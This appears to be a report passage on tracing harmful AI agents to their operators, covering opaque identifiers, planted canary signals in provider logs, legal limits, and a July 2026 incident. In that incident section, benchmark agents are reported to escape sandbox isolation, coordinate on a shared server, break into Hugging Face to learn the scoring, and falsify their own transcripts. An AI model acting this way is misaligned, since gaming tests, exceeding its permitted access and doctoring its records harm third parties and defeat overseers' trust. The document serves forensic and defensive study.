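For 17b, the retailer might receive 8f3c and a delivery company 21ad, though real identifiers would be much longer. Neither company could tell that the two belonged to the same instance, but the contractor could recompute both using its key. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly suggest that an organisation replace the list of earlier actors with an opaque identifier before a request leaves its network, and keep the key to that identifier in-house. The retailer can check that 17b has permission to delete without knowing Dana's name, and Flanagan makes the same point about agents in general.

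The retailer would lose very little from this. It would send 8f3c to the contractor, which would find the instance and stop it. The 50 shops would lose a lot more, because each would hold a different identifier and none could see the pattern. They would also have to rely on the operator to connect the orders, and the operator might be responsible for them.

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose to avoid this by encrypting the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. The shops could then send their suspicious orders to the auditor, who could link them without the operator's help. But the auditor could also link everybody else's orders, so users would have to trust the auditor instead of the shops. This seems reasonable for payments or medical records, where independent auditors are already common, but harder to justify for everyday browsing.

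The contents of the records need protection too. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let a transparency log hold only a hash of a conversation, with the conversation stored elsewhere. The entry would still reveal that an interaction took place and roughly when. A plain hash also gives little protection to short or predictable messages. If the retailer has 100,000 customers, anyone who knows the form of the deletion command can compute the hash for every customer number in well under a second and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the message before hashing prevents this if the value stays secret until an auditor needs it.

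The contractor also has to decide how long to keep the records that connect identifiers to instances. If it discards them after 30 days, the retailer can't trace a deletion it discovers six weeks after it happened. Keeping them for years would let the retailer trace almost any deletion, but would also leave a long history of what Dana and her colleagues asked their agents to do, which a thief could steal or a court could demand.

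## Searching a provider's logs for planted signals

An identifier helps only if the agent's operator attaches it. When the operator can't or won't, the provider's log may be the only record that connects the agent to an account. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron and colleagues propose a way to find the right entry in that log without the operator's help.

The victim's log records what the agent did, and the provider's log records which account was used. But if a victim reports that an agent flooded a service at 10:10, the provider has nothing to search for among thousands of sessions. Investigators can already connect the two logs through platform records, payment trails and court orders, as they do for human attackers. They have to do this one incident at a time, however, and Chocron and colleagues expect agents to cause far more incidents than investigators can handle that way.

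The proposal relies on an agent having to pass what it reads to its model. If somebody plants a distinctive signal, called a canary, in a web page or message that the agent reads, the signal should turn up in the provider's log next to the account.

### How a search works

Victims don't send requests themselves. An authorised party, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, acts for them, and the provider checks who is asking and keeps a record of each request. A search has six steps:

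1. The authorised party lists n signals that would look natural in the situation and secretly picks k of them at random.
2. It plants the k signals in content that the agent is likely to read.
3. It notes the time τ at which the agent reads them, and allows a margin δ on either side for delays and inaccurate clocks.
4. It sends the k signals, the time window from τ − δ to τ + δ, and a threshold m to every provider that takes part.
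5. Each provider counts how many of the k signals appear in the inputs of each session active in that window. It lists the sessions with at least m, highest counts first.
6. The provider reviews the list. It can warn, slow down or suspend an account itself, or pass the result on for legal action.

The provider runs the search itself, so the authorised party doesn't see the contents of unrelated sessions. The provider searches only the sessions active during the short window, rather than its whole log, which keeps the work manageable.

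Planting signals is simple when the agent accepts messages. A police officer who takes over a scam victim's side of a conversation can put the signals in the next reply. An agent that chooses its own targets is harder to reach because the authorised party has to predict where it will go. If the agent keeps returning to one place or works through a company's staff in order, the authorised party can leave a file in its path that records when somebody opens it.

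According to Chocron and colleagues, a wrong prediction means a missed detection but not a false match, because the agent never reads the signals. That holds for a private file, but if the signals are on a public web page, other people's AI systems may read them. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites that gave every visiting program different details, then asked 18 AI chatbots about the sites. The chatbots often repeated details that the sites had shown only to search engines, and some answered from stored copies. A session can therefore contain a planted signal even if its agent never visited the page. Giving each visitor a different signal, as Seiden and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

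### Exact strings

The simplest canary is a string that is very unlikely to occur anywhere else, such as an invented reference code in a support message. The provider only has to search for that string, so k and m can both be 1. If the string is a random UUID, which has 122 random bits, an accidental match is practically impossible.

Chocron and colleagues recovered every reference code they put into conversations and every identifier they planted in replies from test web servers. Search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, up to the 13,000 they tried.

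Strings can fail to reach the model even when nobody is trying to remove them. Speech recognition may mishear a code read out over the telephone, and a browsing agent may summarise a page before the model sees it. Strings are more likely to survive in visible text than in hidden parts of a page. When a language model extracted the content of web pages, the eight most durable kinds of string survived more than 60% of the time.

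Exact strings would suit the retailer, whose contractor has no reason to interfere with them. The database could put a different reference in its reply to each deletion request. Only the instance that sent the request would receive that reply, and its harness would normally pass it to the model. If a deletion proved harmful, the provider could search its logs for the reference and find the session.

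The retailer may not need to have planted anything. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input as a canary if it is unique within the time window. The deleted customer's number might qualify, unless several instances had looked up the same customer.

### Signals carried by meaning

A semantic canary is a feature of the content that remains when the wording changes. It might be a habit of giving very precise figures in a conversation, or of conceding a point and then reversing it, or it might be material on a web page that belongs in a library catalogue or on a local government site. Chocron and colleagues intend these signals for cases where the operator may be trying to avoid identification. They prefer features that the agent needs for its task, because its software is likely to pass those on to the model.

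A language model suggested candidate signals, and Claude then checked how often each one occurred in 500 ordinary items. Only candidates of moderate frequency were kept, because a very rare feature would look out of place and a very common one would be poor evidence. This left 30 signals for conversations and 28 for web pages.

The provider needs a classifier to find such features, because a text search can't. The classifier estimates, for each signal, whether a session contains it. It can work from the session's text or from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text.

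No single signal identifies a session, because many innocent people also give precise figures, for example. A combination of five signals is much more distinctive, since there are 142,506 ways to choose five from a list of 30. Even if the operator knows the full list, it doesn't know which five the authorised party has drawn.

### Choosing the threshold

The provider could insist on finding all k signals, but it would then lose the agent whenever the classifier missed one. The m-of-k rule tolerates some misses. If a session shows each signal with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that it shows at least m of them is the sum, from i = m to i = k, of

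C(k,i) × q^i × (1−q)^(k−i)

where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i signals out of k. Suppose that the provider recovers each of five planted signals 90% of the time, and that each one also occurs by chance in 10% of other sessions:

| Signals required, out of five | Chance of finding the right session | Chance of matching an unrelated session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 99.9% | 41% |
| 2 | More than 99.9% | 8.1% |
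| 3 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

Three or four is clearly the best choice here. A small outside test, *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, found a similar pattern using simple keyword rules. Requiring one signal wrongly matched 14% of 200 unplanted chats, and requiring two matched none. (With only 200 chats, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.)

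Real signals, however, are not independent. At one setting in Chocron and colleagues' cyber tests, the average unplanted session set off 6.3 of the 28 detectors, or 22.5%. If the detectors were independent, at least five of a given seven would go off in about 0.8% of these sessions, but the measured figure was 3.8%. Some sessions evidently set off many detectors at once. This could easily happen with web pages, since a wholesaler's page may also look like a shopping catalogue.

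### The tests

Chocron and colleagues tested semantic canaries in three settings:

- **Conversation.** They generated 200,000 conversations of twelve messages each with a small language model. To plant the signals, a language model rewrote one of the user's messages for each signal. About 180,000 conversations without signals served to measure false positives.
- **Web.** They planted signals in pages drawn from a sample of 10,000 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and compared them with about 200,000 unaltered pages.
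- **Cyber.** An agent tried to break into fifteen practice websites that they had built for the purpose. They recorded 300 attempts without signals, using half to set the detectors' thresholds and half to measure false positives.

With five planted signals, they reported these results:

| Setting | Signals required | Planted sessions found | Unplanted sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
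| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The identical 96.4% figures come from very different amounts of data. Only 28 cyber sessions had five planted signals, so the cyber figure is 27 out of 28. The cyber false positive rate is also imprecise, because one more false match among 150 sessions would raise it by 0.7 percentage points.

A false positive rate of 10.6% is too high for most purposes. Requiring all five signals on web pages reduced it to 2.0%, but the detection rate fell to 86.3%. Planting more signals improves both rates. With nine signals and a threshold of four, the search found 99.4% of the planted conversations.

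Chocron and colleagues point out that the planted web and cyber examples were longer than the unplanted ones, and that they did not compare examples of equal length. A detector has more chances to find a signal in a longer text, so length alone may explain some of the measured success. For the same reason, long innocent sessions could match more often than the reported rates suggest, and agents' sessions are often long.

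Detection also falls when an operator's software rewrites inputs before they reach the model. In the conversation tests, it fell from 96.4% to as little as 19.2%.

All the tests used synthetic conversations about everyday requests for help rather than a provider's real logs. The false positive rates could be quite different on real logs, which also contain programming, translation and the work of other agents.

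### When most matches are false

Even a very low false positive rate causes trouble when the provider has to search many sessions. At a stricter setting, which required six of nine signals, Chocron and colleagues found 79% of planted conversations and wrongly matched only 0.2% of the others. Suppose that 10,000 sessions are active in the time window and one of them belongs to the harmful agent. The search then produces about 9,999 × 0.002, or 20, false matches. The chance that a given match is the right one is

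0.79 / (0.79 + 20) ≈ 4%

The same arithmetic is why most of the web shop's flagged senders were innocent. The search also misses the harmful agent 21% of the time, and when it does, the list contains only innocent sessions.

The authorised party can plant a new set of signals and ask the provider which sessions match both times. If the two rounds are independent, the harmful session matches both with probability 0.79², or 62%, and an innocent one with probability 0.002², or one in 250,000. A session that matches twice is then the right one with a probability of

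0.624 / (0.624 + 0.04) ≈ 94%

Large providers may have far more than 10,000 sessions active at once, and they would need another round:

| Independent rounds | Chance that the harmful session matches every time | Share of matches that are right, 10,000 sessions | Share of matches that are right, 1 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 62% | 94% | 13% |
| 3 | 49% | More than 99.9% | 98% |

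Real rounds are unlikely to be fully independent. Someone who habitually gives precise figures will probably do so in both rounds, and a long session that sets off many detectors will keep setting them off. Drawing new signals helps only partly, because two random draws of nine from a list of 30 share 2.7 signals on average.

The effect can be large. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 innocent sessions each match 20% of the time, and the rest never match. The average false positive rate is still about 0.2%, and the first round still gives 20 false matches. But four of those will match again in the second round, compared with the 0.04 expected if the rounds were independent. A double match would then be right only 13% of the time.

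Waiting between rounds would help, because many innocent sessions will have ended by the next round. If only a tenth were still active, the four repeated false matches would fall to 0.4, and a double match would be right about 61% of the time. The provider could also search the same period for sets of signals that nobody had planted. Every match would be false, so the provider could measure how often the same innocent sessions match repeatedly.

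A harmful agent may have started a new session by the second round, in which case the provider has to compare accounts instead of sessions. Large customers are then more likely to be matched by chance, because their accounts have more sessions. An innocent account with 200 active sessions has a 33% chance of at least one false match in a round, and an 11% chance of false matches in two independent rounds.

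Other evidence can narrow the search. If the retailer already knows that the harmful agent is one of the contractor's 200, the provider needs to search only those agents' sessions. It can expect 0.4 false matches in one round, and a match is correct about two times out of three.

### A mark that travels towards the source

A single planted signal or packet mark is weak, partly random evidence, but many together support a strong conclusion. A packet mark reveals at most one link of a route, so the victim of a flood collects many of them. Similarly, a single semantic signal might appear in thousands of innocent sessions, so the provider looks for a session that contains many.

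A packet mark travels with the attack to the victim, but a canary travels the other way. The victim's side writes the canary, the agent carries it back to its model, and the provider reads it. Flow watermarks travel in the same direction as canaries.

Planting a signal in the reply helps when agents share a gateway. Router marks added beyond the contractor's gateway can't distinguish its 200 instances, but the gateway has to return each reply to the instance that requested it. A signal in the reply therefore reaches one instance and then enters that instance's model calls.

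The victim's side also doesn't need a flood of traffic or cooperation from routers. A page or message can hold far more than the 16 bits available to Savage and colleagues, so the agent can pick up all k signals in one reading. However, the method only works if somebody reaches the agent while it is still reading and the provider keeps an honest log.

### What the search cannot find

The search can't trace an operator that runs a model on its own hardware. Even when there is a provider, the victim may not know which one. The authorised party would then have to ask several providers, and each additional log brings more false matches. The company that developed the model may not hold the data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Amazon is responsible for processing the data when Claude is used through its cloud service, Amazon Bedrock, so the request would probably have to go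 to Amazon.

An agent that has stopped running can't read a newly planted signal, but the provider can still search its logs for something distinctive that the agent read earlier, as long as those logs exist. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, and Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Both make exceptions, for example when the law requires them to keep data longer.

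Some business customers have arranged for their providers to keep no prompts or replies. Anthropic introduced 30-day storage for some of these customers in 2026, then announced an alternative in which the customers would store the data themselves or with a cloud company. If the operator holds the only log, the investigator must again rely on the operator.

A successful search identifies a session and an account. Many people may share the account, for instance through a proxy service, but the session could still identify one of the contractor's instances if the log gives each instance a separate session. If the harness sends all 200 instances' calls under one session identifier, the search can find the matching call, but connecting that call to an instance requires the contractor's own records.

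### Whether providers would run the search

Chocron and colleagues assume that providers will answer authorised requests and keep them secret from the operator. Current policies don't fit these assumptions well. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", but the authorised party is trying to find out which account is involved. OpenAI also informs users before it gives their data to a government, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. On request, it will preserve US users' data for 90 days and then for another 90, which would at least stop evidence from being deleted during that time.

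OpenAI, however, appears to have found an account from the text of a conversation. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a US investigation into websites that hosted child abuse material. The sites' administrator told an undercover agent what he had typed into ChatGPT and what it had replied. A judge approved a warrant for data on whoever had entered those prompts, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet. Pfefferkorn considered a false match very unlikely because the prompts and replies were so specific.

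That was close to an exact-string search, except that nobody had planted the text. A semantic search is legally more delicate because it can return twenty innocent people, with or without the suspect. It resembles a reverse warrant, in which police start from an event instead of a suspect and ask a company to identify everyone whose records match.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned such a warrant. After a bank robbery, police asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after. A 6–3 majority ruled that obtaining the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, but did not ban the practice (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*).

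*Chatrie* concerned phone locations, so it does not settle how courts should treat prompts. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), written before the ruling, argues that prompts and replies are the contents of electronic communications, which US police need a warrant to obtain. Pfefferkorn expected years of litigation over how *Chatrie* applies to AI and urged AI companies to refuse overbroad searches of prompts. EFF, a digital rights group, also wants them to resist bulk requests. Pfefferkorn notes that warrants for phone locations grew to more than a quarter of all US warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored the data and could no longer comply.

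The canary protocol has some protection against this kind of growth, since the provider does the searching and doesn't have to hand over anything about sessions that don't match. In *Chatrie*, Google first gave the police anonymous data and named people only after the police had narrowed the list. A provider could similarly withhold all names until a session had matched in at least two rounds. It could also investigate a match itself, without telling the police, but it would need to look at the session before suspending anyone, because suspending every match from a single round could cut off 20 innocent customers.

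Chocron and colleagues designed the protocol to handle many incidents, but providers' legal departments have handled few requests so far. Anthropic received two government requests for the contents of conversations in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts. It prefers governments to ask the customer directly where possible. That would work for the retailer, which can ask the contractor, but most victims who need a canary search don't yet know who the customer is.

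## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which 1,200 agents had to be told apart

In July 2026, Hugging Face could not tell who had broken into its servers. The intruders turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing, and investigators then had to work out which agent had done what.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program by using a particular flaw. Each agent ran in a sandbox intended to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another on Artifactory, a server from which they all fetched software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13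 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after cutting off the intruders. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions. It knew how they had got in, and it recognised the work of automated agents acting from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". It did not know which model the agents ran on, but thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. The disclosure named no operator.

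Much of the evidence pointed to other people. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents relayed requests through a program that somebody was running on a machine rented from Modal, a cloud company. They also used logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Once inside, they left commands in a public Hugging Face dataset for the compromised servers to collect, so tracing one of those servers' connections would have led back to Hugging Face's own website.

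It was also hard to see how many agents there were. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline from 27 July, explains how "the agent pivoted and moved laterally", in the singular. The figure of 700 came a month later, from OpenAI's records. The retailer has the same difficulty telling 200 instances from one busy program.

### How the two investigations met

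OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intruders had taken its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

While investigating, OpenAI's staff examined files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

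The credentials alone would have been weak evidence if others could also have found them online. The storage account made a coincidence much less likely, and the server name pointed directly to OpenAI. Hugging Face's own records therefore contained a good clue to the operator, though neither company's report makes clear when Hugging Face noticed the name or understood whose server it was.

The discovery was also partly luck, because a different set of actions had triggered the alert. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection. It had also missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when its staff linked a suspicious network scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team decided the run could continue.

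Outsiders without access to either company's logs later found more evidence. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes chains of links on a public link-shortening service, in which each link held a piece of code and the address of the next. One chain contained a script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network, and another referred to OpenAI's Artifactory server. The researchers decoded more than 80,000 of these items, and Hugging Face confirmed that they matched material from its own investigation.

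### A label that pointed to the wrong people

The program on the Modal machine was called CyberGym, which is also the name of a benchmark project related to ExploitGym. On 29 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an unnamed source who linked the machine to that project.

The next day, Hugging Face corrected its account of the third parties. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers and their infrastructure had played no part in OpenAI's test. An unknown third party had set up the program and labelled it CyberGym. The program had a feature that the project's own version lacks.

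The label showed what software someone claimed to be running, and anyone can install software under a familiar name. Modal's customer records would be better evidence of who rented the machine, but they would only identify another victim, because the agents had broken into that customer's program.

### Names the agents chose themselves

OpenAI could see far more than Hugging Face, but the message board did not reliably show which agent had written each message. An agent posted a message by creating a folder on Artifactory with the message as its name. Agents usually included a handle they had made up. During an earlier episode in May, they had all used the same Artifactory credential. OpenAI removed it from new runs in early July, but this did not give each agent its own identity. One agent observed that the board was "unauthenticated" and that anyone could post under any name.

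The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A second agent with the same task also took a name beginning with PHASEONE. METR's investigators at first thought the word referred to a phase of a joint project, and didn't learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit to OpenAI.

The agents also confused one another. On 13 July, one reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of that day 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but nothing outside the board connected the key to a particular run. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

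### Matching messages to transcripts

The investigators were two staff members from METR, which studies the risks of advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them two main collections of data: a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions.

The investigators could check the handles against the agents' transcripts. When an agent posted a message, its transcript normally recorded the action that created the folder, including the text, so the investigators could search the transcripts for the action that wrote a particular message on the board. After doing this at scale, they concluded that a handle usually did refer to one consistent agent.

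The search works only if the collection includes the transcript of the agent that wrote the message. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR checked 15 messages about the attack, it traced only three to the agents that wrote them, and OpenAI's more thorough search traced six. In a test of about 300 messages, OpenAI traced a quarter and estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

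An investigator who relied on that first collection could easily have overstated the role of its agents. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first collection. It used a simpler rule for these, selecting ExploitGym transcripts from the period if they mentioned the board's location.

To test the enlarged collection, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent look for the author of each:

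| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent, or an agent whose script posted the message, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found no author | 1 |

(METR's more detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its categories is probably off by one.)

Some transcripts ended before their agents had stopped posting. Two other messages came from an agent whose sandbox had crashed and restarted from an earlier state, which erased the part of its transcript that covered them. The agent later saw the messages on the board and reasoned that it did not remember sending them, so it could not have told investigators from memory whether it wrote them.

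Matching the messages to transcripts let METR identify which agents had taken particular steps. PHASEONE10841 started the board and suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. Another agent, 38148c, found working ones and posted them. The next day 38148c discovered how to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private files, and JAN183411 was then the first to run its own commands there. None of the three carried out the attack alone, and hundreds of other agents joined in after reading their messages.

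### What a sample of 100 can show

METR concluded that agents in its collection were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. The sample gives a best estimate of 99%. To see how firm this is, suppose the true share were only 95%. The chance of finding at most one message without an author would then be

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 3.7%

A share of 95% or less is therefore unlikely but possible. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 94.6% to almost 100%. The sample supports "over 95%" fairly well, but "well over 95%" depends more on the best estimate.

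Finding the exact action is harder. The 93 successes are consistent with a true rate between about 86% and 97%. Many transcripts have small gaps, so METR estimates that its data contain a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

A random sample can also miss something rare. If a group of agents outside the collection had written 1% of the messages, or roughly 600, there would be a 37% chance (0.99^100) that the sample of 100 included none of them. So the test shows that the collection is nearly complete, but it can't show that every important agent is in it. The test also doesn't measure how often the AI searcher chose the wrong author. Such errors were probably uncommon where the searcher found the exact text of a long message in a recorded action, and more likely where it relied on a handle and the context.

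The test covered only the main board, which OpenAI estimates held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through Artifactory. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, though METR thinks this was a small minority of the traffic.

### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. The investigators needed those timestamps to establish which agent had discovered something and which agents had copied it, but OpenAI said it could not recover them all in the time available.

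They looked for transcript entries where an agent had seen the time, for example in a reply from a website, and assumed that the entries between two such points were evenly spaced in time. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 100 and 10:20 at entry 140, they would place entry 110 at 10:05. The method is less accurate when one action takes much longer than the others.

OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so that METR could check the results. For ten of them, the agent had seen a clock, and the results were right to within a few seconds. The other ten results were estimates, which were right to within a few minutes. Because only ten estimates were checked, there would still be about a 6% chance of finding no larger errors even if a quarter of all estimates had them.

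METR also ran a much bigger test, removing known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 cases, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered parts of the transcripts where times are easy to estimate. The estimated times are accurate enough to show which day an agent joined the attack, but not always which of two agents acted first.

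### Records that agents had falsified

METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own actions. The agents were trying to fool the benchmark's scoring, which they wrongly believed would include a check of their transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, easily recognised tests, but its search missed at least one known case and could have missed subtler ones.

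A log supports attribution only if agents cannot alter it. An agent that can edit its own record could remove a harmful command, and one that can also write to another agent's record could make that agent appear responsible. The operator should therefore keep the log where agents cannot change it and compare it with records made elsewhere, such as those of the service that received the request.

The board gave METR a second record to compare with the transcripts. A message that appeared in both was much better evidence than a message that appeared in only one. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator access to Artifactory. METR saw agents try and fail to change or delete messages before then, but it had no transcripts from 19 July, so it could not rule out later changes.

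Hugging Face also kept its own logs. An investigator with access to both companies' data could check whether an action in a transcript had reached Hugging Face.

### The limits of the investigation

The agreement with OpenAI limited METR to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. It left out the agents' earlier use of message boards during training, the later breach of OpenAI's own systems, and whether the agents had attacked anyone else. METR's figures therefore describe only this attack.

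The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Because both the board and the transcripts came from OpenAI, the check on 100 messages could reveal a missing transcript, but not a message missing from both. An OpenAI researcher helped METR examine the rest of the storage area, and they found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

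Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, so people could read only a small part. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. It once overlooked a large amount of data, and it tended to accept agents' own views of what they were doing. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but was not confident it would have noticed.

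AI analysis also produced the figure of 700 attackers. The classifier counted any agent that clearly helped the attack, for example by looking for exposed Hugging Face credentials, so an agent could be counted without entering Hugging Face's servers.

METR acknowledges that its staff wanted companies to keep inviting outside investigators after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. This influence probably matters more for how the report describes OpenAI and the agents' behaviour than for a count such as 93 out of 100, but readers cannot repeat the count because the full transcripts are not public.

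### What a commercial deployment would lack

METR could trace the messages because one company owned nearly everything involved. In a shared commercial deployment, several parties would hold the evidence:

| | OpenAI's test | A shared commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | OpenAI, which ran the model, the harness and the shared server | The provider, the operator and the outside service each hold a part |
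| What the records contain | Each agent's reasoning and actions, with small gaps | The provider has the model calls, and the operator may have kept nothing |
| Whose transcripts investigators must search | Those of test agents | Those of customers, most of them uninvolved |
| Effect of stopping every agent | A test ends early | Many customers lose a service |

OpenAI could stop the danger without knowing which agents were responsible. It ended the active ExploitGym runs soon after the July alert. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family. A provider could hardly shut off a popular model for every customer who uses it.

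The investigators received the larger set of transcripts on 15 August, more than a month after the attack. By then, a provider that deletes its logs after 30 days would have deleted those from 8 to 13 July, unless someone had asked it in time to preserve them.

The contractor with 200 instances is in a better position than most, because it runs the harness and could keep full transcripts. It could search them for the command that deleted the customer's data, which would be easy to recognise by the customer's number. If its transcripts had about as many gaps as OpenAI's, the search would find the exact action roughly nine times out of ten. If the gateway added an identifier to each request, the contractor would not need to search.

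If two firms shared the retailer's login, however, neither would have all the transcripts. Each would have to search its own, and the retailer would have no easy way to verify a firm's claim that it found nothing.
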